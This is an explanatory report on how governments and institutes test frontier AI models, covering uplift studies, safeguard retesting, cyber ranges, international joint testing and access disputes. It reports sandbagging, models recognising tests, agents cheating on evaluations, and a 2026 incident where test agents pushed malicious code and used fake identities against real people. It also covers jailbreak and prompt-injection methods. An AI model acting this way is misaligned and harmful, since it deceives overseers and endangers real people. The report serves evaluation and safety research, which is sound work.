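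A jailbroken model may not help an attacker any more than an internet search would, so researchers run uplift studies to measure the difference. They give one group of people an AI model and another group only internet access, set both the same task and compare the results.

In an AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote procedures for viral recovery (producing live virus in a laboratory). The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

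Odds are easy to misread because the same odds ratio can mean a large or small rise in the success rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would have been 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34%, with a confidence interval of 24% to 47%. If only 1% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate would have risen to less than 5%. A government judging how serious the risk is needs both groups' success rates as well as the odds ratio.

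Producing a virus also takes much more than a good written procedure. In other studies, AISI found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not prove that consulting the model more helped, because diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

Small design choices can change the result of an uplift study. Biology students start with an advantage over office workers, a participant with a month learns more than one with an afternoon, and the model adds less when the control group is good at searching the web. Governments have not yet settled how to make these choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISSI's draft guidance, which dates only from 24 November.

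### Reporting and retesting

The testers then report to the developer, which needs enough detail to reproduce each attack. After the developer makes changes, a retest should include the original attacks and variations on them.

OpenAI describes such a cycle for GPT-6 Astra. Its staff and outside testers look for jailbreaks, the company fixes what they find, and regression tests check that attacks from earlier rounds no longer work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

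Even a careful retest applies to only one version of a model on one date. Developers update models after release, and the version testers saw may have had different safeguards from the public version. AISI gives both as reasons for caution about its own figures.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a forbidden answer during a retest, and the safeguard blocks every one. That is still too few attempts to show that the safeguard is secure.

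If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − p)^300. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass this test about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). After 300 attempts with no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the public sent a million similar requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures.

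If a safeguard never fails in testing, testers can estimate the upper limit of its failure rate, with 95% confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

The calculation also makes the test look stronger than it is, because three hundred rewordings of the same trick are not independent, and an attacker does not pick requests at random from the kind the testers tried. A cleverer attack might still work even if every attempt in the test fails, so a clean result is less conclusive than a single success, which proves that an attack is possible.

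### A hardened network

AISI's most striking recent result was a success of this kind on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. In the tests behind the *Trends Report*, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of one range but seldom the other two.

During 2026, models began to complete entire simulated cyberattacks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network six times in ten. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system three times in ten, which no model had done before.

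Those ranges contained weaknesses that AISI had planted for the agent to find. For its next range, Zero Energy, AISI tried to build a properly defended network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no intentional route in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

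The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The agent started with no login details, on a machine that could reach the network. AISI asked it to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section, and gave it no hints about how to do so.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
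|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. There were only 12 runs, but all of them succeeded, so by the reasoning used above for clean tests, we can rule out a true success rate below about 78% at 95% confidence. The agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's Henry de Zoete wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

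The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other caveats from AISI's technical report. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

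AISI had also misconfigured the router, which let the agents fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test did not establish that either model could have got through the outer defences, which would be the first obstacle in a real company. But the internal systems were hardened as well, and the agents still had to break into them.

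An earlier assessment by Irregular, a private testing company, was more reassuring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two assessments used different networks, and AISI's router error may explain part of the difference in results. The budget may matter too, since the median successful run by GPT-6 Astra in Zero Energy lasted almost two days.

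Real networks are harder to attack than Zero Energy in some ways and easier in others. Most organisations use cloud services, which the range did not include, and have staff who might notice an intruder. They also have old equipment and careless users, which make attacks easier. The agent could get better results with a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human expert directing it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help such an expert.

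### Models that recognise tests

A model can make a test unreliable by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. Testers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does badly. A model that sandbagged on questions about weapons could reach the public with weaker safeguards than its abilities require.

AISI confirmed that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, when instructed to. Even some open-weight models several generations behind the frontier can do this. It is harder to establish whether models sandbag without being told to. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no explicit reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, though, models identified that they were being tested and behaved differently.

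That search could catch only models that wrote their intentions down. AISI has also tried probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well for both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's text became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both methods became less accurate. Deliberate failure is hard to detect partly because it can look exactly like an honest mistake. Probes also need access to a model's internal workings, which an ordinary connection to a developer's servers does not provide.

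Disguising a test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Models that cheat

An agent can also cheat by scoring well in a way the testers did not intend, such as finding a file that contains the answer or looking up another person's solution. Unlike sandbagging, which hides a model's ability, cheating can make a model look more capable than it is at the skill the test was meant to measure. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

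Testers cannot tell from a final score whether an agent cheated, so they have to examine what it did. Long agent runs produce too much text to check by hand, and AISI has released a free tool, Transect, that helps testers follow an agent's work and pick out the parts that deserve a closer look. Cheating can also be a warning sign, because an agent that ignores the intended limits of a test may do the same outside it.

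### When test agents acted against real people

On 28 July 2026, a week after the cheating report, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action.

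*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and some agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. AISI found no real-world harm.

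AISI's choices had made this possible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and switched off the filters that block malicious activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and AISI had no system for watching the test while it ran. Some of the tasks also contained errors that led agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed.

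Near-impossible tasks may push a model towards rule-breaking, but they do not explain every case. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, quotes AISI as saying that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions to solve the task properly. AISI had never told them to deceive anyone. The previous December, Greenberg had reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

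AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three, with the NCSC's support, and could resume most of its testing. Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which had been standard in cyber tests. AISI monitors evaluations as they run so that it can block actions outside the permitted limits. It has also reconsidered how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions.

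These changes make sense whether or not anyone can explain the agents' behaviour. But an agent without internet access lacks a tool that real attackers use, so a safer test may be less realistic.

### Did the model think the people were real?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulated environment for AISI to investigate whether the agent had believed that everything, including the maintainer, was part of a simulation. Such a belief might make the incident seem less alarming. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

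The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other developers produced similar results. A month earlier, AISI had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that the situation is a simulation. Otherwise, a bad excuse in the model's written reasoning could lead testers to dismiss a real fault.

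Their evidence is limited because the recreated targets were simulated. But the original incident involved real people, so a tester cannot attribute the behaviour to the artificial setting alone.

Anthropic's separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. This is a much higher rate than the 10 in 122 for all the models together. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

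Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have improved through training, or they may have become better at noticing a test. Improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but a model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may not behave well outside tests.

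### Testing during development

OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own that summer in which agents went beyond their instructions during tests. Such incidents expose a gap in government testing. The usual check shortly before release comes too late if an agent can already do damage while the developer is training it or using it internally.

On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices and controls AISI thinks developers most urgently need. AISI argued that rapid progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the proposals as guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models. The proposals followed Burnham's commitment at the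 United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

AISI hopes the practices will later inform formal technical standards. It says it is not trying to impose requirements, and it has no legal powers to do so. Voluntary guidance is weaker for internal work than for public products, because outside researchers can test a product once it is on sale but depend on the company to tell them what its unreleased models have done.

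## What have countries learned by testing models together?

Governments learned more about testing than about the models themselves from three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. Competent teams got different scores from the same model, and safeguards that worked in English sometimes failed in Japanese or Korean. The most concrete findings about leading commercial products came from a separate partnership between Britain and the United States.

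### How the International Network works

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India and China are not members. The US was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The UK is Network Coordinator in 2026, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that it would use the role to turn members' discussions into written guidance.

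Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have promised each other little. In their mission statement, they planned to share research and the results of their national tests "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to share. They also publish selectively as a group, and in the reports on the second and third exercises they concealed which model got which score.

In February 2026, members' list of open questions included what evaluators should share. Canada's institute later argued that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons and details of jailbreaks. That advice is about publication and does not settle what one government should tell another in confidence.

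The members also have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI wanted technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would keep advocating for US interests.

| Exercise | Models | Material | Languages | Grading | Who ran the models |
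|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | 14, in one benchmark | Automatic, against known answers | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025, multilingual | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 10 | One AI judge, then people | Singapore; separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks per language | 9 | Two AI judges and people | Singapore; variations by France and South Korea |
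| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks | Not compared | Success or failure at the task | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

### November 2024: the same model with different scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate the best models, but their aim was to find out whether they could work together.

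Singapore, the UK and the US tested a model on a set of primary-school maths problems. It scored 89.9% in Singapore's first test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's output to find out why the scores differed. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they had set different limits on the length of an answer and used different methods to pick out the final number. A model that reaches the length limit before it finishes its working gets no marks, even if the working is right. After the teams resolved these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

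A reading test produced a larger gap, this time with no bug to explain it. Some questions had no answer in the text, which tested whether the model would invent one. The scores combined precision (the share of the model's answer that was right) with recall (the share of the right answer that the model gave). Britain measured 73.3%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7%.

The American team had refined its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. A government worried about misuse may prefer the American approach, because a determined attacker will also experiment with instructions. The lower scores from basic instructions may be more realistic for a hospital that wants to know how a chatbot will perform with ordinary staff.

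The American team also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. But the team gave it worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the difference.

### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

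*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual tests and lists nine participants, not including the United States. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records the American institute as absent only from the third exercise. The two accounts may differ because the second exercise also had a cybersecurity strand.

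The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. An AI model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people who knew the language checked the grades. When the people disagreed with the AI model, the institutes used the human grade.

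People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The pattern reversed on privacy, where one model's English answers were acceptable about 8% less often than those in its best other language, and the other model's about 14% less often.

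### What a test in one language would have missed

One model had a serious weakness that the average did not show. Japan's institute reported how the two models handled 251 attempts at prompt injection. In a typical attempt, the model was told to keep a password secret, or to discuss only the logged-in customer's bank account, and the attacker tried to make it disobey. The model with the weakness failed to resist 66 of the attacks in English (26.3%) and 160 in Japanese (63.7%).

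A British team testing only in English would have concluded that the model resisted about three in four attacks, and missed the 94 extra successful attacks in Japanese. A Japanese team testing only in Japanese would have found the weakness but not how much it depended on language, which matters because a developer might need to add Japanese examples to the model's safety training to fix it. The weakness also matters in Britain, because an attacker there can use a translation program to put a request into Japanese.

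The other model's gap was smaller, from 23% in English to 33% in Japanese. South Korea's institute independently found the same pattern. Of the 127 cases in which the models' answers differed between Korean and English, the attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 and only in English in 29.

A separate exercise that Singapore organised with institutes from nine Asia-Pacific countries supports this result. Its main finding, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), was that safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English. IMDA, the Singaporean regulator behind the exercise, argued in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* that nobody can test every language alone. Countries therefore need a consistent method so that they can rely on each other's results.

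### How translation and grading distort the results

A translated prompt may no longer test the same thing. One prompt was meant to get the models to violate the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so copying it would not be a violation under Canadian law.

The models also sometimes replied in a different language from the question. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese safety score mostly measured replies in other languages.

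A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. French testers told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then gave it a coded question about the first crewed moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country and passed the test.

Automated grading also introduced errors. When the French team asked a model for a password it was supposed to protect, the model refused, but revealed the password by saying that it was not "Delta012". The AI judge recorded that the model had kept the password secret.

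People found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese-language answers to the crime, privacy and intellectual property prompts unacceptable. The AI judge rejected 41 of these and accepted the other 40. Testing with the AI judge alone would have given a failure rate of about 10%, compared with the 20% that people found. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted.

This matters more because the judge was not equally lenient in every language. Its ratings matched people's on 90% of those Japanese answers and 97% of the French ones. If two languages had the same true failure rate of 20%, and the judge missed half of the bad answers in one and none in the other, its scores would show a false gap of 10 points.

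Human graders are an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. One person graded all the Farsi answers. The guidelines required the Cantonese grader to accept instructions for making a fake video of a public figure because the model had included a warning. The grader thought this rule was questionable.

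### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every Network member except the United States as a participant, although the hacking tests used software that the American institute had written.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as email and banking programs, so they could not harm anyone. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a request to publish a file of social media posts, one of which included a password. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

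On average, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. Not every failure involved dangerous behavior. An agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to help or could not use the tools, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in such technical failures. Translation caused some failures too, for example when a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent had to search.

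English had only a small advantage overall, and it disappeared for the weaker model. The sample was too small for fine comparisons. A pass rate of 40% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points.

The AI judges did worse than in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks and the other on 28%, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In some runs, an agent started to carry out a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

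AISI led the hacking tests, in which the teams changed one setting at a time to see how much it affected an agent's success. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process barely helped, though AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models.

Even the findings on method need checking against the full report. Seah and colleagues found that the agent they call Model E got worse as testers increased the randomness of its output, while Model F did not. AISI's web summary swaps the two models.

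### Who runs the tests

The institutes divided the work unevenly. Adan and colleagues examined each member's documented role and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran some tests of their own in the later exercises. Kenya and Canada helped with translation, grading and analysis, but neither is documented as having run tests in any exercise.

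Kenya's role grew from grading answers in the second exercise to designing tasks in the third, but Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with its own instruments. So Kenya's institute might not be able to repeat the test on a new model without help. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap and recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise.

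Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the division, and both countries may have chosen their roles. Still, the arrangement has a practical drawback, because the AI judges made most mistakes in languages whose speakers had the least control over the grading tools. Hindi and Telugu are the clearest cases, since no Indian institution belongs to the Network.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

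Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They wrote it for outside organisations that test models on behalf of businesses and governments.

Much of the advice deals with problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should grade all models' answers by the same rules, but may give each model different instructions to find out the most it can do. This would have helped the three teams whose reading scores differed in 2024. Evaluators should also compare an AI judge's verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers, keep full records and report whether safeguards were on.

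Members also agreed that testers should not report results on the same questions they used to refine the test. As a starting point, they suggest using two to five questions for first experiments and most of the rest for refining the instructions, while holding back 20 to 30% for the final score.

Suppose a tester tries ten sets of instructions, each with a true success rate of 80%. On 100 questions, each score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 86%, so a tester who reports only that score will overstate the true rate by about 6 points on average.

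The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade, mainly of capability. Members left out agents, uplift studies, red-teaming of safeguards and the interpretation of results. These are some of the hardest parts of a government tester's job, so two institutes could follow the guidance closely and still disagree about whether a model was safe to release.

Even within these limits, members did not agree on what an evaluator with little money should do first, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. France's institute has since suggested starting with a light test and going further only if the result could change a decision. No one has a settled way to measure whether a model has detected that it is being tested when its output does not mention it.

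AISI said in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that members would next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

### What Britain and the United States found

Pairs of institutes can work with fewer compromises than larger groups. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and Britain and Australia made their own agreement in May 2026. The British-American partnership has produced the clearest published example of joint testing that led to a fix.

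In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with AISI and CAISI. Both companies gave the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. This would let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

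AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic said the government testers got past its safeguards with coded text and false claims that a person had already reviewed the conversation. One of their discoveries led the company to restructure its safeguards.

The one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent is impressive, but it does not show how quickly a company can deal with a jailbreak, because the flaws were largely conventional software bugs. The companies also chose what to disclose, so these accounts do not show how many weaknesses remained.

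### Methods before findings?

A government will learn little from the Network's publications about whether the newest model is dangerous. The exercises used old or unnamed models, and the organisers said that results were not their main concern. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the one in July 2025, and the most capable models had changed several times in between.

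The usual defence is that countries must agree on methods before they can compare results. The first exercise supports this, because a careless reader could have mistaken a difference in software settings for a difference in safety. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from tests of three agents, carried out for the South Korean and Singaporean institutes. The two teams agreed on 12 office and customer service tasks and on how to grade them, then each built its own version of the test.

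The two teams still got different results. In Singapore's runs, the agents completed between 16.7% and 58.3% of attempts correctly and without mishandling data, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. In South Korea's runs, the range was 15% to 35%. The same agent was the safest overall in both countries, but the teams disagreed about which was the most accurate. Comparisons between institutes that did not plan their tests together would be even less reliable.

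This is a good reason to be slow about publishing rankings, but a weaker reason to be slow about looking for flaws. CAISI showed that an attacker could hijack ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw, without an international standard. Other countries can use a working attack even if institutes disagree on how to score it.

The multilingual exercise came close to combining the two kinds of work. It found a specific weakness in Japanese and Korean that developers could investigate, and it produced advice on how to test for it. The Network could repeat those tests on current models using the prompts it has already translated, which would cost far less than designing a new exercise.

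## Who gets to test a model built in another country?

Governments can test a model together only if at least one of them has access to it. For a closed model, access depends on the developer and, as Britain found out in September 2026, on the developer's government. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but by then attackers can use it too.

A country can be at risk even from a model that isn't sold there. A criminal abroad could use such a model to attack a bank over the internet, and the bank's government would have no authority over the criminal, the developer or the servers running the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude Mythos model led finance ministers and central bankers to hold crisis meetings. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant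 the attention of all the finance ministers".

### How Britain lost early access

Britain used to get early access to American models. The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes included sharing access to models, according to AISI. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The following month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

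On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, as the Financial Times first reported. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had announced that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Anthropic did not explain why AISI had missed this model.

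Anthropic also released a public version, Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). AISI could test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but only with those safeguards on. That was a serious limit, because the safeguards covered cyber capabilities that Anthropic described as the strongest it had released.

OpenAI was still cooperating. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI tested it that week, according to Jones.

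### The White House's request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official also gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

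It is unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) applies it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, keeping it from AISI does little to protect American systems, because attackers can buy access too. The stated reason makes more sense for a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1.

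Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, goes further, saying a White House order prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but Anthropic had released the model more than three weeks before Politico's story. Stan says only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

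On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind, although the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

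Much of this account comes from unnamed sources. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so people in both governments gave the same account. At first, the only source for the reversal was a single newspaper. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

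The evidence for what happened to AISI is firmer. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which needed OpenAI's help. Those tests support the report that cooperation resumed.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days.

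The American concern was partly reasonable, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may find some in government systems, and officials would want to fix those before more people could use the model. But the two institutes could have tested the models at the same time, as they did in 2024, and sent any flaws in American systems to US agencies first. AISI could only ask for access, even though Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Most other countries' institutes already had much less access.

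### What US testers found in Chinese models

Washington has less control over open-weight models. Its pre-release review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). CAISI instead tests the leading Chinese models and publishes the results.

| Model and developer | Test date | Method | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | November 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
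| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | Several benchmarks combined into one score | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Published July 2026 | A combined score and tests of safeguards | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models, but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026, with AISI | 41 tasks on attacking known software flaws, and 10 runs on a simulated network | Well behind the best US models but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

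CAISI's combined score accounts for how hard each task is. A 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If the stronger model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points lower would solve it about 9% of the time. If the stronger model solves an easier task 90% of the time, the weaker one would solve it about 47% of the time.

The Kimi K3 test gives the most detail on hacking. CAISI (2026) and AISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of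 the 41 tasks.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The one success does show that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it access.

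The institutes published these findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model as a service and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. This gave defenders very little warning, but more than they would have had if the testers had waited for the weights. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

### How far behind are open models?

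AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test behind its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on cyber tasks. One used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt. The other was The Last Ones, which each model attempted ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

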